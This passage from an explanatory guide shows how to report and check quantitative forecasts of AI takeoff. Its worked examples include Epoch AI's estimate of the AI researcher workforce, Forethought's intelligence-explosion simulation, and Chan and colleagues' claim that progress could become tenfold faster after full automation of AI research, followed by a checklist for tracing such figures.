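If the errors are independent, a threefold uncertainty in the first number hardly widens the range, because the larger uncertainty in the second dominates. Better data on OpenAI's chips would then narrow the range much less than better data on how many tokens a day of research takes. But the errors may well be related. A larger model needs more computation per token, so a company can produce fewer tokens with the same chips. If the model also reasons at greater length, it needs more tokens for a day's work, and both changes shrink the workforce.

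Epoch AI let both numbers vary and got a 90% interval of 400,000 to around 300 million workers, with a median of 7 million. That interval is about as wide as the independent range in the bottom row.

All of these ranges assume that AI able to replace an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models. Epoch AI counted workers only for tasks that AI could already do. Chan and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to AI with expert-level research ability, which may need far more or far fewer tokens for a day's work than the models in their benchmark produced. If a model cannot do the work at all, no number of tokens is enough, so the division is meaningless. Nobody knows how much to widen the interval to reflect uncertainty about this assumption, so anyone who reports the figure has to state the assumption in words. Coordination needs a similar caveat, since by Trammell's argument 20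 million AI researchers might achieve far less than 20 times as much as one million.

### Showing what each assumption does

One remedy is to publish the range of results from every analysis a reasonable person might choose, as METR did when it gave 1.1 to 2.9 alongside its statistical interval for Anthropic. A sensitivity table is more informative because it shows which assumption leads to which result. This one varies the method of estimating a worker's day and keeps OpenAI's capacity at Epoch AI's estimates.

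| Basis for one day's work | Amount needed | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought, 380 words a minute | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Benchmark runs used by Chan and colleagues | 500,000 tokens | 38 million |
| GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Computing power of a human brain | 10¹⁵ operations a second | about 0.1 million |

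Epoch AI's median combines the estimates based on human thought and on METR's tasks. Epoch AI includes an estimate based on the brain's computing power only for comparison. That estimate, about 100,000 workers, is below the median's entire 90% interval. (The post describes it as 500 times smaller than Epoch AI's own estimate of 7 million, but 7 million is only about 70 times 100,000.) The brain's computing power is also uncertain. Carlsmith's plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second would give about 12 million workers at the low end of the range and about 1,000 at the high end.

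Token-based methods are better for today's AI because they use what real models produce. But the brain is not obviously a worse guide than GPT-5 to the running costs of an expert-level AI that nobody has built. A reader who saw only the 90% interval would not know that the choice of method could change the answer so much.

Authors can also say where each input came from. In this calculation, the message count is Epoch AI's projection from a reported figure for June 2025, the number of chips is an estimate from news reports, and the size of GPT-5 is an outsider's estimate. Readers then know which number to replace first when better information appears.

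Published code makes the replacement easy, and Epoch AI released its code for this estimate. Code also lets others check the arithmetic and compare the program with the text, which is how the critic of *AI 2027* found that the two didn't match. But rerunning a program with the same guesses gives the same answer, so it doesn't test whether the guesses are right.

### Separate labels for probability and evidence

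A 50% probability can describe a coin that people have tossed thousands of times or an event nobody knows anything about. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses separate labels to distinguish such cases. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the system.

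Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these ratings to judge their confidence in a finding, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. Likelihood is a separate scale for probabilities. "Likely" means at least 66%, "about as likely as not" means 33–66%, and "unlikely" means at most 33%. The guidance also requires a "traceable account" of how the authors got from the evidence to the rating.

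What they report depends on how much they know. The last column of the table adds takeoff figures that seem to fit each case.

| What the evidence can establish | What to report | Takeoff figure |
|---|---|---|
| Not even the direction of an effect | Evidence and agreement only | Whether software progress would keep accelerating with fixed compute |
| An order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, plus confidence in any assumption that strongly affects the result | The AI workforce, at best |
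| A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence | Yearly growth in training efficiency |
| The probability of an event | The probability, provided that confidence is high or very high | None so far |

Forethought's simulation gives about a 60% chance that software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one. Forethought's summary calls this "probably", but on the IPCC's scale it is "about as likely as not". Mastrandrea and colleagues add that authors should not use that phrase to express a lack of knowledge. The evidence behind the 60% is limited, since published intervals for the returns to research (r) mostly include values on both sides of 1, and experts disagree. Under the IPCC's rules, Forethought would report the limited evidence and the disagreement, and leave out the probability.

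This seems too strict for takeoff. Governments and companies have to make decisions before the evidence is robust, and a forecaster who withholds a probability leaves them to guess it. It would be better to give the probability, call it a judgement, and say that the evidence is limited. The IPCC's words for probabilities are less useful than its ratings of evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues themselves prefer numbers when there is enough information, partly because readers may interpret a word like "unlikely" differently when the consequences are severe.

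Mastrandrea and colleagues' advice on expert judgement applies directly to takeoff forecasts. Experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from not understanding a process well, and groups tend to settle on a shared view and become too confident in it. They suggest that all members write down their own estimates before any discussion. Publishing the individual estimates also helps. In the *AI 2027* forecast, readers learned more from the separate columns for Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch than they would have from an average.

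### The dispute over Forethought's simulation

When Davidson posted *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* on LessWrong, one reader objected that the model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. For example, Forethought had put the room for "fundamental improvements in the brain's learning algorithm" at a factor of 3 to 30, and the reader asked why it couldn't be 300 or 3 million. Known physical limits barely constrain that factor. The reader mainly worried that people would see a 40-page paper with a Monte Carlo simulation and assume it contained much more evidence than it did.

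Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code and that the paper is long because it examines each input from several angles. Explicit parameters let others see the reasoning, change a number and see how the result changes. Davidson conceded that the input in question was "especially ungrounded", that it came largely from asking people with relevant expertise to guess, and that its range should have been much wider. Davidson also removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of its aim, and said that an earlier draft had more caveats, which reviewers thought excessive.

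Another reader then found an addition error. Forethought had listed several ways in which AI could learn more efficiently than a brain and given their combined upper limit as 12 orders of magnitude, which it lowered to 10 as a precaution. The listed figures add up to 14. Davidson reran the simulation with an upper limit of 16, to allow for other underestimates too. The chance of compressing three years of progress into one year barely changed. The chance of compressing more than ten years into one rose from about 15% to about 25%, and the chance of compressing more than 15 years into four months rose from about zero to about 10%.

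This episode supports both sides. Nobody could have found such an error in an unexplained guess, and the rerun showed within one discussion which results it affected. But the rerun also showed that the probabilities of the most extreme outcomes depend heavily on a number for which there is hardly any evidence. The 60% is less vulnerable to this problem, but it depends on the initial speed-up, which Forethought based partly on five people's estimates.

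Manski (2011), in *Policy analysis with incredible certitude*, criticises analysts who express certainty about a policy's effects when their conclusions rest on unsupported assumptions. Giving a probability doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. Manski's later paper discusses an online tool from the US National Cancer Institute that calculates a woman's risk of breast cancer. The research article behind the tool reported how imprecise such estimates can be, but the tool shows only a single number. One medical guideline recommends different care above and below a five-year risk of 1.7%, so a woman whose result is 1.8% needs to know whether her true risk could easily be 1.2%.

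By this standard the critic is right about Forethought's summary. It gives single probabilities, with a "~" in front, and describes their uncertainty only in words. Readers are warned that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted", but they can't tell from this whether 20% could just as well be 5% or 40%. Manski makes the same complaint about the US Congressional Budget Office, which told Congress in 2017 that its estimates for a health-care bill were uncertain but still predicted, without a range, that the bill would cut deficits by $337 billion over ten years.

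The same standard supports Davidson's decision to build a model. An intuitive guess, which one commenter suggested would be better given such uncertain inputs, would also be a single number and would hide its assumptions. Manski recommends first working out what follows from assumptions weak enough to be credible, then showing how stronger assumptions narrow the result, which requires an explicit model. Davidson's rerun does this on a small scale, and the summary could have reported its results as a chance of about 15% to 25%, depending on how far software can improve. Manski also finds little evidence for the common belief that the public can't cope with uncertainty, so there is no strong reason to leave out such a range.

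### The same figure reported badly and well

A bad report of the workforce estimate could read:

> OpenAI already has enough computing power to run 20 million AI researchers.

A better one takes more words:

> If AI as good as an expert researcher took about as much computing power to run as today's models, OpenAI's computers could do the daily work of very roughly 1 million to 500 million researchers, not counting losses from coordination. The evidence is limited, and nobody knows how much computing power such AI would need.

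The bad version drops the condition about cost. The word "already" suggests that the researchers are available now, but only the computers are. The bad version also gives one number for a quantity that could be 20 times smaller or larger.

The better version puts the condition first, where someone who shortens the sentence is less likely to cut it. Its range allows for a tenfold error in both inputs and is rounded to one digit, because more digits would suggest precision the inputs lack. The range has no probability attached, because the tenfold errors are judgements, and the evidence is rated separately. The sentence describes an amount of work instead of a number of researchers, because the calculation counts tokens and cannot show what millions of copies would discover together. A writer short of space could still say "perhaps millions, if expert-level AI is as cheap to run as today's".

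## One claim checked from headline to source

In the autumn of 2026, news reports carried the claim that AI might one day make a year's progress in about five weeks. It comes from the article by Chan and 21 colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist. They calculated that, after full automation of AI research, progress could become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years. The claim is good to practise on because they published every step and readers can check it with a pocket calculator.

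### Finding the exact wording

In the Axios report *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) writes that "in one scenario" a year's worth of advances could occur in a matter of weeks. Olson later lists several obstacles but doesn't define the scenario. In *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Dong (2026) gives the five-week figure in the headline without conditions, but includes most of them in the body. Dong also calls five weeks an extreme case, although the figure comes from averages of central estimates. In their summary published through GovAI, the research institute where Chan works, Chan and colleagues omit the figure and mention only years of progress compressed into months or less.

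The original sentence says that the pace would increase tenfold within about 1.5 years "if r stayed at these levels and no other bottlenecks emerged", where r, the returns to research, is 1.2 to 1.9. It also assumes full automation, so the 1.5 years start when AI can do all AI research, not in September 2026. Chan and colleagues think full automation within a few years should be taken seriously, but they don't give a date.

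The words "no other bottlenecks" exclude every obstacle in the article except diminishing returns. One excluded obstacle is a shortage of data. The article cites a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. Synthetic data might fill the gap, especially in fields where a computer can check the results.

In the article's main text, "AI progress" becomes ten times as fast, but the calculation in the supplement is for the growth rate of software quality, measured as training efficiency. If software accounts for half of recent AI progress, as Forethought assumes in its model, then making software progress ten times as fast with no growth in compute would make overall progress five times as fast. A year's worth of overall progress would then take about ten weeks.

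### Opening the cited sources

The calculation has three inputs. Two are λ, which measures how strongly progress responds to research effort, and β, which measures how quickly discoveries get harder. Chan and colleagues took both from Ho and Whitfill and averaged each across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The third is the initial doubling time of software quality, 4.5 months, which comes from the benchmark study by Ho and colleagues.

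Ho and Whitfill warn in a footnote that the data can't determine λ and β separately. This matters because the time to a tenfold pace depends on the difference between the two exponents, not just their ratio. They also warn that fixed compute could cut r to a third, and progress would then slow down. So one of the two cited sources includes a calculation that reverses the claim.

The benchmark study's "4.5 months" figure is less precise than it looks. To separate the effect of software from that of compute, Ho and colleagues needed to know how much ability a model gains from extra training compute alone. They estimated this from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each, because models within a family share algorithms and data. The average gave a central estimate that training efficiency grows about sixfold a year, or doubles every 4.6 months.

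The three families give different growth rates, however. LLaMA 2 implies fourfold growth a year, the original LLaMA fivefold, and LLaMA 3.1 twentyfold. Including the statistical error, the range runs from no growth to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the doubling time would be five to six months.

### Repeating the calculation

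With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the difference is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. For the pace to rise tenfold, software quality must double log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add the doublings together:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The arithmetic is correct. A formula that needs no rounding gives the same answer and makes it easy to try other values:

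time to a tenfold pace = 0.9 × first doubling / (1 − 0.5^(λ−β))

Without the 0.9, the formula gives the time until the pace becomes infinite, which is 19 months. In this model the pace is inversely proportional to the time left until that moment, so it reaches ten times its starting value when a tenth of the time is left. An infinite pace is impossible, so the equation must fail at some point. The claim holds only if the equation stays accurate until two months before the pace would become infinite.

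"Ten times as fast" describes only the end of the period. At the starting pace, 8.5 doublings would take 38 months. In the model they take 17, so progress averages a little more than twice the starting pace.

### Changing one input at a time

Only the first row of the table is Chan and colleagues' result; the others are new calculations with the same equation. β stays at 1.01 in the rows where r changes. The last column shows how much software would have improved by the time the pace reached ten times its starting value.

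| Input changed | Time to a tenfold pace | Gain in software by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | 360-fold |
| First doubling takes 2.8 months (LLaMA 3.1) | 11 months | 360-fold |
| First doubling takes 8 months (the 2024 estimate) | 30 months | 360-fold |
| First doubling takes 31 months (Gundlach and colleagues, small fixed budget) | about 10 years | 360-fold |
| r = 3.212, the top of the interval for language models | 5 months | 3-fold |
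| r = 1.9, the highest central estimate | 9 months | 13-fold |
| r = 1.2, the lowest central estimate | 31 months | 90,000-fold |
| r = 1.069, the bottom of the interval for language models | about 7 years | 10¹⁴-fold |
| Same r, but λ = 1 | 23 months | 3,900-fold |
| Compute makes up two-thirds of research effort and stays fixed | never | – |

The central estimates of r give between 9 and 31 months, so "about 1.5 years" is one point in a wide range, even before counting the error in those estimates. The intervals for the other two fields extend below 1, and if r is below 1, the pace never rises tenfold.

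The λ = 1 row uses the highest value Ho and Whitfill consider realistic. It keeps the same ratio and changes only the two exponents, which adds six months.

The compute share matters most. With r at 1.39, the ratio of the averaged exponents, labour would have to account for more than 72% of research effort for progress to accelerate. Ho and Whitfill estimate that it accounts for about 33%, and Greenblatt's formula uses 55%. If Forethought is right that experiments that need less compute can make up for fixed hardware, this row is too pessimistic. No calculation with these inputs can settle that disagreement, because it is about how research works.

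### An input that counts twice

Changing one input at a time can mislead when two inputs depend on the same measurement. The rate of software progress sets the length of the first doubling and is also the numerator of r, which is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Anyone who uses a faster rate for the doubling time should also use it to calculate r.

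Ho and Whitfill's estimate from OpenAI's staff and compute assumes that software improves about threefold a year, but a 4.5-month doubling time means a 6.3-fold improvement a year. The table uses the same rate in both places and keeps β at 1.01.

| Software progress per year | First doubling | r from OpenAI's data | Time to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 0.96 | never |
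| 6.3-fold | 4.5 months | 1.60 | 12 months |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 2.00 | 6 months |

Progress slows down after full automation if the rate is below a threshold of about 3.2-fold a year. All three estimates from the LLaMA families are above that threshold, but the error ranges for two of them extend well below it. These values of r also don't include the reduction for fixed compute.

Chan and colleagues instead used the estimates of r based on counts of papers. Those estimates also have a rate of software progress in the numerator. Ho and Whitfill took that rate from earlier studies, so the same mismatch may affect the published calculation. If the rate behind r was slower than 6.3-fold, a consistent calculation would either use a higher r or start with a longer doubling time.

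### Does the result fit what else is known?

Software can't improve forever. Forethought guesses that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement will remain when AI can first replace human researchers, so a 360-fold gain, which is about 2.6 orders of magnitude, fits within the limit. In the row for r = 1.069, the pace rises tenfold only after 14 orders of magnitude of improvement. On Forethought's median guess of 11, software would reach its limits before then.

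The assumption that r stays constant is a more serious problem. In Forethought's model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. If r starts at 1.39 and software can improve by 11 more orders of magnitude, r drops below 1 after about three of them. By then the pace has risen only four- to fivefold, and it declines afterwards. Even with 16 orders of magnitude, the pace peaks at seven to nine times its starting value. Nobody knows that r would fall so steadily, but a reader who accepts both Forethought's picture of the limits and the tenfold figure must also assume a higher starting r or an initial jump in pace.

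The equation also treats every improvement as if it made the AI researchers better immediately. In practice, some improvements reach them only when a company has trained a new model, which can take three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time one pass through the feedback loop takes the "generation time". Ord shows that growth can't head towards infinity within a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero, and concludes that such growth is harder to achieve than recent models based on economics suggest.

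If the AI workforce improves only once every three months, when a new model is ready, the published inputs imply that the pace takes a little more than three years to rise tenfold, instead of 17 months. The pace here is averaged over each three-month round. This is a pessimistic case, because companies can improve a model after its main training run, and better efficiency could shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities and say it is unclear how much they can help.

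One omission works in the opposite direction, because the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out the sudden jump in research labour that full automation would bring. Each company now has a few thousand human researchers, and full automation would add the equivalent of millions. With a λ of 1.40, a workforce 5.2 times as large would immediately make progress ten times as fast, and one a thousand times as large would make it about 16,000 times as fast, which is implausible. The equation is therefore a poor guide to such a jump, and leaving it out was sensible, but some jump is likely. If full automation at first made progress eight times as fast, which is Forethought's median guess, the pace would reach ten times today's about two weeks later. If it only doubled the pace at first, reaching ten times would take about eight months.

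The jump also changes the meaning of "never" in the row for fixed compute. With compute at two-thirds of research effort, a thousandfold increase in labour would at first make progress about 25 times as fast. Diminishing returns would then bring it below ten times within three weeks, after software had improved between five- and sixfold. Progress can therefore be ten times as fast without an intelligence explosion, so someone who hears of a tenfold pace would still need to know whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

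### Looking for independent evidence

News reports that repeat the claim add no evidence for it, and neither do later statements by the same people. Davidson, one of the 22 authors, took METR's findings about Anthropic as moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. Davidson was weighing new data, but with much the same model of the feedback loop.

A better check is Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which GovAI published four weeks after the original article. Tadepalli and Chan share an employer, but Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress that Chan and colleagues combine into one number. More capable AI can do a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient AI does more work per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do. In this model, an explosion with fixed compute and human labour requires both to improve fast enough,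 and neither can make up for the other.

Using data on recent progress, Tadepalli finds that capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency is at the borderline. In a Monte Carlo simulation, an explosion happened in 49% of runs. This supports Chan and colleagues' view that an explosion is possible, but it supports their timing less, because Tadepalli counts any self-sustaining acceleration as an explosion, even a slow one (seven years for r = 1.069).

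The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of Tadepalli's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other parameters together. The calculations above are also sensitive to this rate, since raising it from threefold to 6.3-fold a year changes the answer from never to 12 months. Measuring the rate better would do more to test the claim than running new simulations.

### Where the caveats are

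Chan and colleagues disclose most of these problems. In the main text, they say that the finding relies on "limited data and stylized modeling assumptions", call the uncertainty substantial, and state the two conditions in the same sentence as the figure. In the next paragraph, they say that, based on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion isn't possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

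The notes at the end contain other caveats, including the 90% intervals for r, its eventual fall below 1, and its lower value when only labour grows. The supplement contains the caveats about ignoring shortages of compute and data and about using estimates from years when compute was growing rapidly.

The supplement also gives reasons r could be higher. For example, counting AI researchers may miss the value of more capable ones, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

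The article gives no range for the 1.5 years. Someone who reads only the main text sees central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, all above 1, and a single date. The same sources allow for a few months, many years or no acceleration, but a reader would have to look up the notes and redo the calculation to learn this. Chan and colleagues also don't repeat Ho and Whitfill's warning about estimating the two exponents separately.

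A fair summary is that, if AI did all AI research and had enough compute and data, software progress might become ten times as fast within a year or two, but this could also take much longer or never happen. That is less memorable than "a year's progress in five weeks", but it still gives governments a reason to prepare.

### A checklist for any takeoff figure

1. Find the earliest publication that contains the figure, and copy the whole sentence along with its conditions.
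2. Write down what the figure measures, when the clock starts, and what counts as the normal pace.
3. Open the sources it cites. Check that the numbers match, and look for ranges and warnings that the later publication left out.
4. List every input and mark it as measured, estimated or assumed.
5. Repeat the calculation. If this is impossible because the method or data are secret, treat the figure as testimony and ask what its authors were able to see.
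6. Change one input at a time within its published range, and note any value that reverses the conclusion.
7. If two inputs depend on the same measurement, change them together.
8. Run the model past the date in the headline. If it soon predicts something impossible, find out what would stop it and whether that could happen earlier.
9. Look for an estimate by other people who used other data. Ten articles that cite one calculation count as one source.
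10. If the figure can't be traced, search for its exact wording and ask whoever used it where it came from. If that fails, don't use it as evidence, however often others repeat it. Use a traceable estimate of the same quantity instead, or say that no reliable figure exists.
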